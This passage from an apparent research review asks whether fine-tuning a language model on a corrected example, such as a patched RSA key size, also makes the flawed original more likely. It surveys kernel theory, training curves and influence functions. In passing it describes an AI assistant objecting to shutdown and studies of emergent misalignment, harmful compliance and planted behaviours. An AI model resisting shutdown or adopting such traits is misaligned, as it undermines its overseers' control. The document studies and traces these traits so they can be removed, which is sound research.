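Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that a fixed kernel may be too strong an assumption for language models, so they assume only that the relative influence of one training example on the others stays fairly stable. To test this on MNIST, they took 20 images of each digit and recomputed the kernel throughout training. The first 30 or so epochs (passes through the data) were messy. After that, the size of the kernel still changed a lot, but the ranking of how strongly digits influenced each other stayed fairly steady.

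A full kernel for a language model required too much computation, so they tracked a lower bound on its norm and the average change in log-probability, whose sign gives the direction of the influence. Both were relatively stable during supervised fine-tuning and DPO. This is weaker evidence than the MNIST test because the kernel could change considerably while the lower bound stays steady, and because both measures come from observed probability changes rather than from gradients.

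In the earlier paper *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) set two conditions for fine-tuning to behave like a kernel method. A linear approximation must describe the model's changes well, and the gradients must stay close to their initial values. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model that fills in missing words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. Eight of the tasks consistently met both conditions.

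Whether a task showed kernel behaviour depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Tasks that read like natural fill-in-the-blank questions tended to show it, whereas one whose prompt was just a colon did not. Malladi and colleagues explain that a model needs to change only slightly if it can already do most of the task. By that reasoning, a kernel should work better for a small edit to the model's own draft than for a correction in an unfamiliar style. But they tested only single-word answers, and their thresholds were lenient, since the linear approximation passed if it recovered half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

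More recent measurements are also mixed. In *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, Kowsher and Chen (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B and found that the average weight drift stayed below 0.011 in every parameter group. They used this to justify computing kernels from the starting parameters. But low drift does not guarantee a stable kernel, because small movements in billions of parameters can add up to a large change in behaviour.

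Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) measured the error in the outputs more directly in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, and compared its predictions with those of a linearized copy. On a sentiment task, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, was 0.54 for ordinary fine-tuning. A divergence of about 0.5 separates a 95% confident prediction from an even split. A strong penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights reduced the divergence to 0.32 but lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. Without such a penalty, a linear model can predict the final probabilities poorly.

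### Adam and softmax losses

Language models usually train with Adam or a close relative, which rescales the update for each parameter using past gradients. Malladi and colleagues show that early in training Adam behaves roughly like a method that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. The matching kernel is

$$K_{\text{sign}}(o,u) = \langle \nabla f(o), \operatorname{sign}(\nabla f(u)) \rangle$$

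A tiny gradient entry for the training example now moves its parameter as far as a large one does, so the ranking of neighbours can differ from the ranking under plain gradient descent. The kernel is also no longer symmetric, so training on the correction may affect the flawed variant more than training on the flawed variant would affect the correction. Late in training, no fixed kernel describes Adam in general, according to work that Malladi and colleagues cite.

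Softmax loss causes a separate difficulty because a target probability of exactly 1 requires an infinite gap between logits, so training never reaches it and keeps changing the parameters. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (Yu, Tian and Chen, 2025) proves that the kernels of two standard kinds of network cannot stay close to their fixed limit if such training continues forever, however wide the network is. Fine-tuning stops after a finite time, so the theorem doesn't rule out a stable kernel over a short run, but it makes the approximation doubtful when a model trains on a small set of corrections until it has memorised them.

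Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, show that wide networks can avoid this problem if training either penalises movement away from the initial parameters or uses label smoothing, which gives every wrong answer a small target probability so that the ideal logits are finite. Their proofs assume random initial parameters. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) extends kernel stability to pretrained networks, including transformer decoders, if they are wide enough. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning uses targets of exactly 0 and 1, so it meets Plenk and colleagues' conditions only if a developer adds the penalty or label smoothing.

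### Direction and ranking, but not the final rate

Because of these approximations, a kernel is best used for qualitative predictions. Its sign can show whether the first training steps on a correction would make a particular flawed variant more likely, and comparing values across variants gives a rough ranking of which would move most. Kowsher and Chen used their analysis this way to predict that the last positions in a sequence carry the richest training signal in models that read from left to right. Sending gradients through only those positions matched or beat full fine-tuning in nearly all their tests.

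Their measurements also suggest why spillover might be common. In the three models they tested, the kernel between examples had an effective rank between 1.5 and 5.2, so most of the gradient signal lay along a few directions. A step on one example will therefore tend to move many others. But those directions may not include the one that separates 1024 from 2048, so a kernel can capture how similar responses generally move and still miss the change in the margin.

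Even with a constant kernel, a response's probability may not rise or fall steadily, because $A$ and $G$ change as the probabilities do. In the previous section's simulation, which had a constant kernel, the probability of 1024 rose from 5% to 8.8% in one step but ended at 4.3%. A prediction from the initial gradients would have captured the first rise but missed the later fall. Predicting the reversal requires updating the probabilities after every step and including the influence of every other training example.

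The final rate of flawed code is even harder to predict, because a kernel calculation applies to one exact string. Gradients can help a developer choose which flawed variants to track during training, but the developer still has to sample from the trained model to find out how often the flaw appears.

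## How much does the flawed variant rise in measured training runs?

In most published measurements, fine-tuning on preferred responses alone also raised the log-probability of rejected ones. In some runs the rise was small and brief, and in others it was about as large as the rise for preferred responses. Most of this evidence dates from 2024. The rejected responses were separate answers to the same prompt, not uncorrected versions of the preferred ones, so the results are better evidence of whether spillover happens than of how large it would be for a small correction.

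### Rejected replies that rise with the preferred ones

The best-known example is a dialogue experiment that Hong and colleagues ran as a pilot for ORPO, a training method that adds a penalty for rejected replies. They trained OPT-350M, which had no previous training as an assistant, using replies from the HH-RLHF dataset. The log-probabilities of preferred and rejected replies rose together, and the rejected replies were sometimes more likely than the preferred ones. Much of that rise may only reflect the model getting used to dialogue.

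That explanation fits less well for a model that has already learned to chat. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran the same kind of training on Mistral-7B after supervised fine-tuning on conversations. They used UltraFeedback, a preference dataset that pairs responses from different models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They also trained Pythia-1.4B on pairs it had written itself. In each case, both the preferred and the rejected responses became more likely.

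Tajwar and colleagues found that the margin between the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses largely converged to zero. They measured this on held-out data, so memorised answers cannot explain the result. The models had learned to write in the general style of the data without learning to favour the better response.

### A small rise followed by a fall

Ren and Sutherland provide the most detailed curves. They fine-tuned Pythia models (410 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5 models (0.5 billion and 1.8 billion parameters) on 5,000 preferred responses from either HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. Every 25 updates, or 100 training examples, they measured the log-probabilities of many texts as responses to 500 of the training prompts.

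In one prompt, a user wants to get the smell of cigarettes out of a room. The preferred reply asks what happened, and the rejected one offers more help if the user describes the situation. Ren and Sutherland had ChatGPT paraphrase both replies. They also tested texts that do not answer the question, including a sentence about a dancing purple cat.

| Text measured as a response to the training prompt | Log-probability during fine-tuning |
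|---|---|
| Preferred reply, the training target | Rose throughout |
| Rejected reply | Rose slightly, then fell |
| Paraphrases of the preferred reply | Rose slightly, then fell |
| Preferred reply to a question outside the training set | Rose slightly, then fell |
| Unrelated English sentence | Rose slightly, then fell |
| Preferred reply to another training question | Rose throughout, but more slowly |
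| The preferred reply with its words shuffled | Fell throughout |

The log-probability of the preferred replies rose from about −130 to −90. The other changes were much smaller. In one run on the dialogue data, the log-probability of replies to questions outside the training set varied by no more than about 10 over the first three epochs, and that of unrelated sentences by no more than about 4. For rejected replies, the curves of all five models in one comparison lie between roughly −120 and −85. Much of that range comes from the models' different starting points, so it gives only a loose upper limit on the rise.

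A rise that looks small on such a chart can be a large relative change. An increase of 4 in log-probability makes a text about 55 times as likely, but a text that starts at −120 is still far too improbable to appear in a sample.

The early rise for unrelated sentences must come from something general, such as a better fit to ordinary English prose, because a purple cat has nothing to do with cigarette smoke. This probably also explains part of the rise for rejected replies. Similarity to the training data still seems to matter, because the unrelated sentences generally began to fall sooner than the replies to questions outside the training set.

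Ren and Sutherland also compared the paraphrases with the answer the model gave before fine-tuning, which became steadily less likely. The likelihood of paraphrases of the preferred reply fell more slowly than that of the original answer, while the likelihood of paraphrases of the rejected reply fell at about the same rate. The pattern reversed when they trained a model on the rejected replies instead. This is good evidence that training on a reply also raises the likelihood of similar texts, although the effect was too weak to prevent the later fall.

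#### Meaning, format and style

The closest thing to a flawed variant in these experiments was a kind of paraphrase that kept a reply's format but changed its meaning as much as possible. These paraphrases usually had higher probabilities than the ones that kept the meaning and changed the words. Ren and Sutherland take this as a sign that fine-tuning may be more sensitive to format than to meaning.

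The evidence for this is weak, since the two kinds of paraphrase can differ in length and in how likely they were to begin with. Another of their comparisons points the other way. When they repeated the measurements with prompts from outside the training set, the curves changed more for paraphrases that kept the meaning than for those that kept the format, so the training examples seem to have affected texts with the same meaning more strongly.

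The writer's style also mattered. Training on one ChatGPT response strongly affected other ChatGPT responses, even when their meanings had little in common. If a model writes the corrections, some of the spillover may therefore go to other text in that model's style instead of to the flawed originals.

#### Answers to the wrong question

Preferred replies to other training questions did not show the later fall. Each is a training target for its own question, so training keeps reinforcing it directly, and some of that effect carries over to other prompts. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with facts or phrases that belong to another. In Ren's example, a model calls an "fscore" function that doesn't exist in the Python library it is using, perhaps because people use the name in forum posts.

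Ren presents this as a hypothesis. It would matter for corrections because a good response to one prompt can be a flawed response to another, and such a flaw could keep gaining probability throughout training.

### Wrong solutions in a 70-billion-parameter model

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested a much larger model, Llama-2-70B-Chat, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The model wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 problems, and the researchers sorted them by whether the final answer was right. Fine-tuning on the correct solutions alone raised the log-probabilities of both correct and incorrect solutions, and the two stayed close.

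Even so, the model's accuracy on maths test problems rose from 55.6% to 65.2%. The two results are compatible because the curves follow particular wrong solutions to the training problems, while test accuracy reflects all of the model's answers to a new set of problems.

Pang and colleagues suggest that the rise in wrong solutions limited the model's performance. Their method, which also penalises the wrong solutions, reached 73.1% after one round. This result fits their explanation but does not prove it, since the penalty could help in other ways.

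In their second comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same model on the human-written solutions that come with the dataset and tracked the same model-written solutions as before. The correct ones barely became more likely, and the gap between correct and incorrect ones was only slightly wider. Accuracy still reached 63.5%, so the model improved almost as much as it had when it trained on its own solutions.

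Pang and colleagues sampled the model's own solutions at a temperature of 0.8, which may explain the difference. At this temperature, a model with two options at probabilities of 80% and 20% picks the more likely one about 85% of the time. Training on such samples raises the probability of the model's usual wording. The incorrect solutions came from the same sampling and use much of the same wording, so their probability rises too. Human-written solutions would not have this effect.

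This result also qualifies the earlier expectation that spillover should be weak when the flaw is already common. Llama-2 got nearly half of the test problems wrong, yet its wrong solutions gained probability. Any one wrong solution can still start out very unlikely, so its probability has room to rise.

### Code models that showed no rise

Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, repeated Ren and Sutherland's design with code. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and two Qwen2.5-Coder models (0.5B and 1.5B) on 2,500 examples and tracked 500 of them. For the correctness task, each pair was the highest- and lowest-scoring programs for the same problem. They report that during supervised fine-tuning the preferred programs became more likely and all other responses less likely.

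Yin and colleagues attribute the fall to the fact that probabilities must add up to one. That is also true in the experiments where rejected responses became more likely, so something else must explain the difference.

One possible explanation is that these models already knew how to write code, so they had less to learn about the general form of an answer. Learning that form makes both good and bad responses more likely. Yin and colleagues also measured every 100 updates instead of every 25, so they could have missed a short rise at the start.

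### Why the results differ

| Study | Largest model | Rejected response | What happened to its log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | OPT-350M | Another reply in the same conversation | Rose with the preferred reply |
| Tajwar and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Another response to the same prompt | Rose with the preferred response |
| Pang and colleagues | Llama-2-70B-Chat | A wrong solution to the same problem | Rose and stayed close to the correct solution |
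| Ren and Sutherland | Pythia-2.8B | Another reply to the same prompt | Rose slightly, then fell |
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | A low-scoring program for the same problem | Fell |

Training length explains part of the disagreement. Pang and colleagues capped their main training runs at 5,000 steps of 16 examples, less than two passes through their 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. Ren and Sutherland trained on 5,000 examples for several passes, long enough for the early rise to fade.

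The rise also depends on the starting model. It was clearest in OPT-350M, which was new to the task, and absent in models that specialised in it. But it also occurred in Llama-2-70B-Chat, which could already solve many of the maths problems, so familiarity with a task does not rule out a rise, especially when the model trains on its own samples.

None of the five studies tracked a close edit, such as changing 1024 to 2048 in the RSA function. Two separate replies usually diverge within a few words, so the measured rises must come mostly from what the model learned about style, format and subject rather than from a shared prefix.

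A close edit would also gain from the shared text, and this gain could be far larger. Suppose someone had made the preferred replies in Ren and Sutherland's experiment by changing one token in the middle of a flawed reply. If half of the 40-unit gain came before that token, the flawed reply would gain 20 units from the prefix alone. To cancel that gain, the flawed token would have to become almost 500 million times less likely. The published curves do not show how the model's choice at that token would change.

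Three teams reported in 2024 that preferred and rejected responses rise together, in models from 350 million to 70 billion parameters, so the effect is unlikely to be an accident of one small model or dataset. Less evidence supports a rise followed by a fall. Ren and Sutherland found this pattern in several models, but Yin and colleagues did not report the initial rise when they repeated the design. In a September 2025 thesis, Ren still described the evidence for the underlying theory as limited to medium-sized datasets and models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. All the models in the table came out before 2025, so the size of the effect in current frontier models is unknown.

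### What the curves leave out

Most of the curves are averages over hundreds of responses. An average can rise because every flawed response gained a little or because a few gained a lot, and a developer worried about one serious vulnerability needs to know which. The averages also combine all the tokens in a response, so they don't show whether the gain came from harmless shared phrasing or from the flaw itself.

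A higher log-probability does not mean that a model's answers are getting better, either. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that when BART and Llama 3.1 were fine-tuned, the average log-probability of their outputs often rose from one epoch to the next while the quality of those outputs fell.

The choice of probability measure can reverse the apparent preference between a bug and its fix. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) studied Java bugs fixed by changing a single line, which are much closer to the RSA example. They compared only the lines that differ, so the shared code before them had no effect on the scores. The fixes scored higher when each line was judged by the probability of its least likely token, but when the models completed the code, they reproduced the bugs far more often than the fixes.

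For example, suppose a fix has three tokens with probabilities of 50% each, and a bug has three with probabilities of 90%, 90% and 30%. The fix's least likely token is more probable than the bug's, but the bug as a whole is almost twice as likely, at 24% against 12.5%.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues also checked whether each version appeared in the models' original training data. Models were considerably more likely to write a bug if the data contained it, but only slightly more likely to write the fix if the data contained that. Because this compares different pieces of code and is not a controlled fine-tuning experiment, other differences between them could explain the result. Still, it suggests that showing a model the fix may not be enough to displace a bug it is already more likely to write.

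Few of the fine-tuning studies measured behaviour alongside the curves, but in those that did, behaviour usually improved. Besides the gain in maths accuracy, Yin and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the better programs raised the share of problems that Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B solved within five attempts from 9.4% to 14.8%. But an attempt can fail for any reason, so this figure does not show whether a particular bug became rarer.

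## What do influence functions show about corrected examples and flawed outputs?

Without retraining a model, an influence function estimates how the model's output would change if one training example had slightly more weight. It can therefore help estimate whether training on a particular correction made the flawed original more likely. Training curves cannot show this because they combine the effects of thousands of examples.

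No published study appears to have computed a corrected example's influence on its own flawed version. Existing studies address related questions, such as which texts most affect a given output and which training examples cause unwanted behaviour.

### The formula and its sign

Suppose a model with parameters $\theta$ has finished training on $N$ examples, and $f$ is the output of interest. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the influence of an example $z$ on $f$ as

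$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^\top H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$$

The gradient on the right gives the direction in which the example would push the parameters. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and describes how sharply that loss curves as the parameters change. The gradient of $f$ converts the resulting parameter change into a change in the output. Adding one more copy of the example changes $f$ by about $\mathcal{I}_f(z)/N$.

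For the RSA fix, let $f$ be the log-probability of the flawed function and $z$ the corrected one. The loss is the negative log-probability of the corrected function, so the minus signs cancel:

$$\mathcal{I} = g_f^\top H^{-1} g_c$$

As before, $g_f$ and $g_c$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A positive score means more weight on the fix would make the flawed function more likely, which is spillover. The influence on the margin is $g_c^\top H^{-1} g_c$ minus this score. Some papers measure the loss on the output instead of its log-probability, which reverses the score's sign.

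### What the inverse Hessian adds

TracIn is a simpler method that needs no Hessian. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, follow the loss on a test example through training and record how it changes each time the model trains on the example of interest. The practical version uses saved checkpoints $\theta_t$ and their learning rates $\eta_t$:

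$$\text{TracIn} = \sum_t \eta_t \, \langle g_f(\theta_t), g_c(\theta_t) \rangle$$

Each term is the gradient product that the tangent kernel also uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that using only selected checkpoints can make the estimate less accurate.

The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data. Giving the corrected example more weight moves a parameter only a little if the move would sharply raise the loss on other examples, and further if the other examples hardly constrain that parameter. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes this adjustment as favouring influence on a specific concept over changes that disturb the model broadly.

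A model with two parameters shows how much this can matter. Raising the first parameter makes the text shared by the two RSA functions more likely, and raising the second shifts probability from 1024 to 2048. Let $g_c = (2, 1)$ and $g_f = (2, -1)$, and let the Hessian be diagonal, with one curvature for each parameter.

| Curvature of the two parameters | Influence on the corrected function | Influence on the flawed function | Influence on the margin |
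|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | +5 | +3 | +2 |
| 8 and 1 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +2 |
| 1 and 8 | +4.125 | +3.875 | +0.25 |

The first row is the same as a plain gradient product. In the second row, the training data contains many functions in the same style, which keep the first parameter from changing much. Training on the fix then mostly changes the key-size preference, and the flawed function becomes less likely. In the third row, the data instead limits changes to the key-size preference, so training on the fix raises the probability of both functions almost equally.

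The plain product and the influence function can both be right, but at different stages of training. Suppose training continues with extra weight on the fix, and the curvature is 8 for the first parameter and 1 for the second. The first small steps follow the plain gradient, so the flawed function becomes more likely. The first parameter soon stops moving because of its high curvature, while the second keeps moving, and the flawed function ends up less likely than it was at the start. This is another possible reason for the rise and fall that Ren and Sutherland measured.

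### Models that stop short of an optimum

The formula assumes that training has reached a single best setting of the parameters, but training of large networks usually stops earlier, and many settings work equally well. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) therefore reinterprets the score as an approximation to the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Grosse and colleagues explain that the PBRF is the result of training on the example with penalties for changing the model's predictions on its training data and for moving its parameters. The Hessian becomes $G + \lambda I$, where $G$ is an approximation that never has negative curvature and $\lambda$, the damping, sets the strength of the penalty for moving the parameters.

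Damping can change the sign of an influence score, and with it the conclusion about spillover. With curvatures of 8 and 1, the flawed function's influence is −0.5 without damping. Grosse and colleagues set the damping to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer. Here that would be 0.45, which gives an influence of −0.22. When the damping exceeds about 1.33, the influence becomes positive, because strong damping makes the score behave like a plain gradient product. A claim about spillover is therefore weak if it rests on one damping value.

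### The first evidence from large models

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to make the calculation feasible for language models. EK-FAC approximates the curvature of each layer separately, using much smaller matrices. They applied it to four pretrained models with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Each query was a prompt with a completion, and they searched millions of pretraining sequences for those that most influenced the completion's log-probability.

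In tests on small networks and on the 810-million-parameter model, EK-FAC matched the PBRF better than plain gradient products did. The sequences that gradient products ranked highest for the language model had no noticeable relationship to the query, so the curvature correction mattered there.

Most individual influences were small. A score of 1 means that one more copy of a sequence would raise the completion's log-probability by 1. Scores above 0.1 were rare in the 52-billion-parameter model, and no sequence scored above 1 for any of the eight plotted queries. One security fix in a pretraining corpus would therefore probably have little effect on how likely the model is to produce the flawed version. It could have more effect in a fine-tuning set, where it would be one of far fewer examples.

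#### More abstract influence in larger models

In one query, an AI assistant objects to being shut down. The most influential sequences for the smallest model shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the top sequence was a science fiction passage in which a computer named Hal asks the crew to stay.

Grosse and colleagues found the same with code when they used a Python binary search with uninformative variable names as a query. An influential sequence for the smallest model repeated the letters A, B and C, while one for the largest was a binary search in Java. English sequences also had more influence on Korean and Turkish versions of a query as the models grew.

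When a fix changes only a few words, a small model is more worrying than a large one, because nearly all the words in the flawed version also appear in the fix. A larger model might apply what it learned about key sizes to programs that look quite different. But its greater abstraction does not guarantee that it distinguishes between the two RSA functions, which have the same purpose and nearly the same text.

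#### Sensitivity to word order

Grosse and colleagues also wrote artificial training sequences to test which changes affect their influence. One query paired the prompt "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with the fictional name Zorald Pfaff as its completion. Rewording a sequence preserved its influence as long as the meaning stayed the same and the name came after the description. Changing the meaning reduced the influence, and removing the name brought it close to zero.

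Influence also fell sharply when the name came first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia". The remaining influence came from the name alone, since deleting the description made no difference. Reversing the order of English sentences and their Mandarin translations had a similar effect, reducing one sequence's influence from 0.116 to 0.030.

These tests measured influence only on the completion, given the prompt. The equivalent for the RSA fix is influence on the probability of 1024, given the text before it. The corrected function does not contain 1024, so the Astrobia result suggests it would have little positive influence on that token. It could still have a strong positive influence on the flawed function as a whole, because the two functions share text.

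The order effect also suggests a risk in explanatory comments. In a corrected function with the comment "RSA key size raised from 1024", the flawed number comes after words that describe the setting. Training on this example might therefore make the model more likely to use 1024 in that setting than training on the same fix without the comment. No one seems to have tested this, and Grosse and colleagues caution that influence functions may miss what a model learns over a full training run. They also studied pretrained models, not fine-tuned assistants.

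### Do the scores work on language models?

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) concludes that influence functions mostly do not. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones, then tried to trace harmful responses back to the harmful examples. When half the data was harmful, three gradient-based methods picked out a harmful example at least 92% of the time. When 8% was harmful, none exceeded 7.3%. A simple comparison of hidden states reached 97.7%.

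One of the three explanations Li and colleagues give is that approximations remove most of the value of the inverse Hessian. They prove that when the Hessian has low rank (the loss curves in only a few directions), the damped inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which would leave only the plain gradient product. But the training examples' gradients lie mainly in those few directions, where the inverse Hessian has its effect, so low rank removes that effect only if the damping is also large compared with the curvature. Li and colleagues also did not test EK-FAC.

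The second explanation, that gradients become unstable as training converges, is harder to dismiss. Near the end of training, the gradient on a corrected response may be small and noisy, so the response's influence on the flawed variant could even change sign between checkpoints.

The third is that parameter changes do not reliably reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless and on harmful data moved Llama-2's parameters by the same distance, but only the harmful data made it comply with most harmful requests. This is a good argument against measuring influence by how far the parameters move, but it is less of a problem for measuring influence on a chosen output, which also depends on the direction they move. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (Quinzan, Munir and colleagues, 2026) uses distance to spot prompts that elicit insecure code,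 so its scores cannot show whether a fix makes its flaw more or less likely.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that measuring influence on a single output favours training examples that resemble it on the surface. A corrected function and its flawed original are nearly identical, so a high score between them could come from their shared text and would not show whether the model had learned the flaw.

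Large gradients can also create a false signal. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour in a model during reinforcement learning and tried to find the training steps responsible. Ranking the steps by gradient size alone did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance, and matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three runs.

### Tracing unwanted behaviour and retraining to check

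The most direct test of an attribution method is to remove the training examples it identifies as causing a behaviour, then retrain the model. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ran this test on emergent misalignment in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which the model gave misaligned answers to about 45% of general questions.

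| Examples removed before retraining | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random 20% | Almost unchanged |
| The 20% with the most influence | About 40% |
| The 20% with the least influence | Almost 55% |

Each filtering experiment used 12 training runs. EK-FAC did only slightly better than a plain comparison of gradient directions, unlike in the tests by Grosse and colleagues. The scores also worked best on the model that produced them, so a measurement of spillover in one model may not hold for another.

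Paulo and colleagues also partly answer the critics. On a mixture of good and bad advice, the safety classifier WildGuard identified the bad examples almost perfectly, while EK-FAC made more mistakes. Yet filtering with EK-FAC worked at least as well as filtering with WildGuard. Li and colleagues judged methods mainly by whether they found examples from the expected category, which differs somewhat from finding the examples that most affect behaviour.

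Kowal and colleagues tested other kinds of flawed data, including insecure code. They measured each training example's influence on a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait such as "evil", rather than on a particular answer. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining reduced the trait in every setting, and this method did better than ordinary influence functions.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports that DPO unintentionally made OLMo 2 7B comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. To trace this behaviour to the training data, the researchers ranked about 378,000 preference pairs by comparing activations. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating DPO reduced harmful responses by 63%, while swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs reduced them by 78%. Ranking by gradients was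 less effective at 30,000 pairs, but more effective than ranking by activations when they removed the fewest pairs.

Other attempts have failed. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, no method tested on an OLMo model, including EK-FAC, beat random removal for most behaviours. Removing 10% of the documents did not stop the model from telling users that their feelings were valid, although fewer than 0.2% of documents contained the relevant words together. A high score can also be misleading about what an example would teach. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), fine-tuning models on web documents that the researchers had linked to misaligned personas did not make the models misaligned.

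In most of the successful cases, influence functions trace bad behaviour to bad training data. For example, in the top-ranked pairs in Goodfire's study, the preferred responses complied with harmful requests. Spillover would mean that a good example makes a bad output more likely, and none of these studies isolates that effect.

### The nearest study

Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, come closest to addressing this question because they compare flawed outputs with minimally corrected versions. They planted errors in a dataset of news summaries, such as replacing "England" with "China", and fine-tuned BART on it. They then corrected the place name in a few of the model's wrong summaries and searched for the training examples responsible for the errors.

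They score each training example by its influence on the flawed summary minus its influence on the corrected one. For one of the planted errors, their ranking scored 96.4 out of 100 with the subtraction and 17.7 without it. When they applied the method to real errors, removing 50,000 suspect examples and retraining cut the share of New York Times summaries that contained invented names of people from 18% to 5%.

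The poor result without the subtraction is indirect evidence for spillover. It suggests that many training examples which make a flawed summary more likely also make its corrected version more likely, so an ordinary score mostly reflects what the two have in common. But Ladhak and colleagues do not report whether training on the corrected summary makes the flawed one more likely. Their method includes a few training steps on corrected outputs alone, and they used the resulting model to score the training set. They could also have checked whether that model gave the flawed summaries a higher probability than before.

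### An experiment that would answer the question

Researchers could test this with the 465 pairs of vulnerable and patched code that He and colleagues collected. They could fine-tune 40 copies of the same model, each on ordinary coding examples plus a different random half of the patched functions. Each patch would be present in about 20 runs and absent from about 20. The difference in the vulnerable version's average log-probability between runs with and without its patch would estimate that patch's effect. The effects of the other patches would largely average out.

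They should record that difference separately for the shared text and for the tokens the patch changed. They should also measure it for an unrelated function of similar length, to show how much of any rise comes from learning to write code in general. They could then compute influence scores from a few of the runs, using several damping values, and compare them with the measured effects and with a ranking by gradient size alone.

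Patches for the same kind of vulnerability may have similar effects, so removing one might change little even if the group matters. A second set of runs should therefore leave out all the patches for one kind of vulnerability at a time. New programs sampled from each resulting model would show whether that kind of vulnerability becomes more or less common.

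## How do explicit negative examples push the flawed variant down?

Supervised fine-tuning on a correction has no penalty aimed at the flawed variant. Explicit negatives add one, by putting the flawed response in the training data so that the loss can lower its probability directly. Most of these methods also train on the corrected response. Tajwar and colleagues write the combined update in a general form, which for one pair is

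$$\Delta\theta = \eta \left( a \, \nabla_\theta \log P(\text{corrected}) - b \, \nabla_\theta \log P(\text{flawed}) \right)$$

The weights $a$ and $b$ are never negative, and supervised fine-tuning sets $b$ to zero. The simplest penalty would keep $b$ constant, but because a log-probability can fall without limit, training would keep pushing the flawed variant down long after the model had stopped producing it. Practical methods therefore reduce $b$ as training succeeds, in quite different ways.

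### Penalising chosen tokens

Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of individual tokens. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, developed it to stop models from repeating themselves. For a position with a corrected token $c$ and a flawed token $f$, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_c - \alpha \log(1 - p_f)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of the second term has the weight $b = \alpha p_f / (1 - p_f)$, and it changes the logits by

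$$\Delta z_f = -\eta \alpha \, p_f, \qquad \Delta z_j = \eta \alpha \, \frac{p_f}{1 - p_f} \, p_j \quad (j \neq f)$$

With α = 1, $b$ is 1.5 when the probability of 1024 is 60% and about 0.05 when it is 5%, so the penalty shrinks automatically as the flaw becomes rarer.

Welleck and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia articles and penalised words that had already appeared in the text. When the model always picked its most likely next word, the penalty cut the share of repeated four-word sequences in its output from 44.2% to 28.3%. The share in human text is 0.6%. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, rose only from 25.6 to 26.9.

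For the RSA fix, a developer would train on the corrected function and mark 1024 as a negative example at the token where the two versions diverge. Every other token receives the ordinary fine-tuning gradient, so the shared code before the key size still becomes more likely. The complete flawed function becomes less likely only if the probability of 1024 falls by a larger factor than the probability of that shared code rises.

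Penalising every token of the flawed function would cause a different problem, because the corrected function starts with the same prefix. Training would push the probability of each prefix token both up and down, and with α = 1 the two effects balance at 50%. If the model had predicted the import line's tokens with near certainty, their probabilities would fall towards 50%. Welleck and colleagues avoid this conflict by removing the true next word from their list of negatives.

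### Widening the margin between two responses

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO as a way to train on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. The loss compares the pair's current margin $m$ with its margin $m_{\text{ref}}$ under a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the model from before DPO:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta (m - m_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that the developer chooses. Both responses get the same weight:

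$$a = b = \beta \, \sigma\big(-\beta (m - m_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The two margins are equal at first, so the weight starts at β/2. With β = 0.1, that is 0.05, and the weight falls to about 0.027 when the margin has grown by 10 and to below 0.001 when it has grown by 50.

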